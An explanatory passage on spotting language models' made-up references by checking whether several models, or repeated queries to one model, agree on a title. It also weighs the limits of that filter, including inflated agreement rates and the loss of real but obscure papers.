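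In Naser's audit of ten models with search off, titles that only one model named matched a real work 16.5% of the time. This rose to 87.4% when two models named the same title and 95.6% when three or more did. Asking a single model the same question several times works almost as well. Of the references that a model gave in at least two of three attempts, 88.9% were real, compared with 28.6% of those it gave only once.

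The medical test by Topaz and colleagues supports the idea, because the models almost never reproduced fabrications already in print. But the 95.6% may be too high for ordinary use, because some of Naser's prompts supplied lists of real papers. If the count includes answers to those prompts, several models could have agreed on a real title just by copying it from the list.

The filter also removes real papers. About one in six of the titles that only one model named existed, and these are presumably the less famous works that a specialist most needs. Looking up each title in an index would keep them but would also raise some false alarms.
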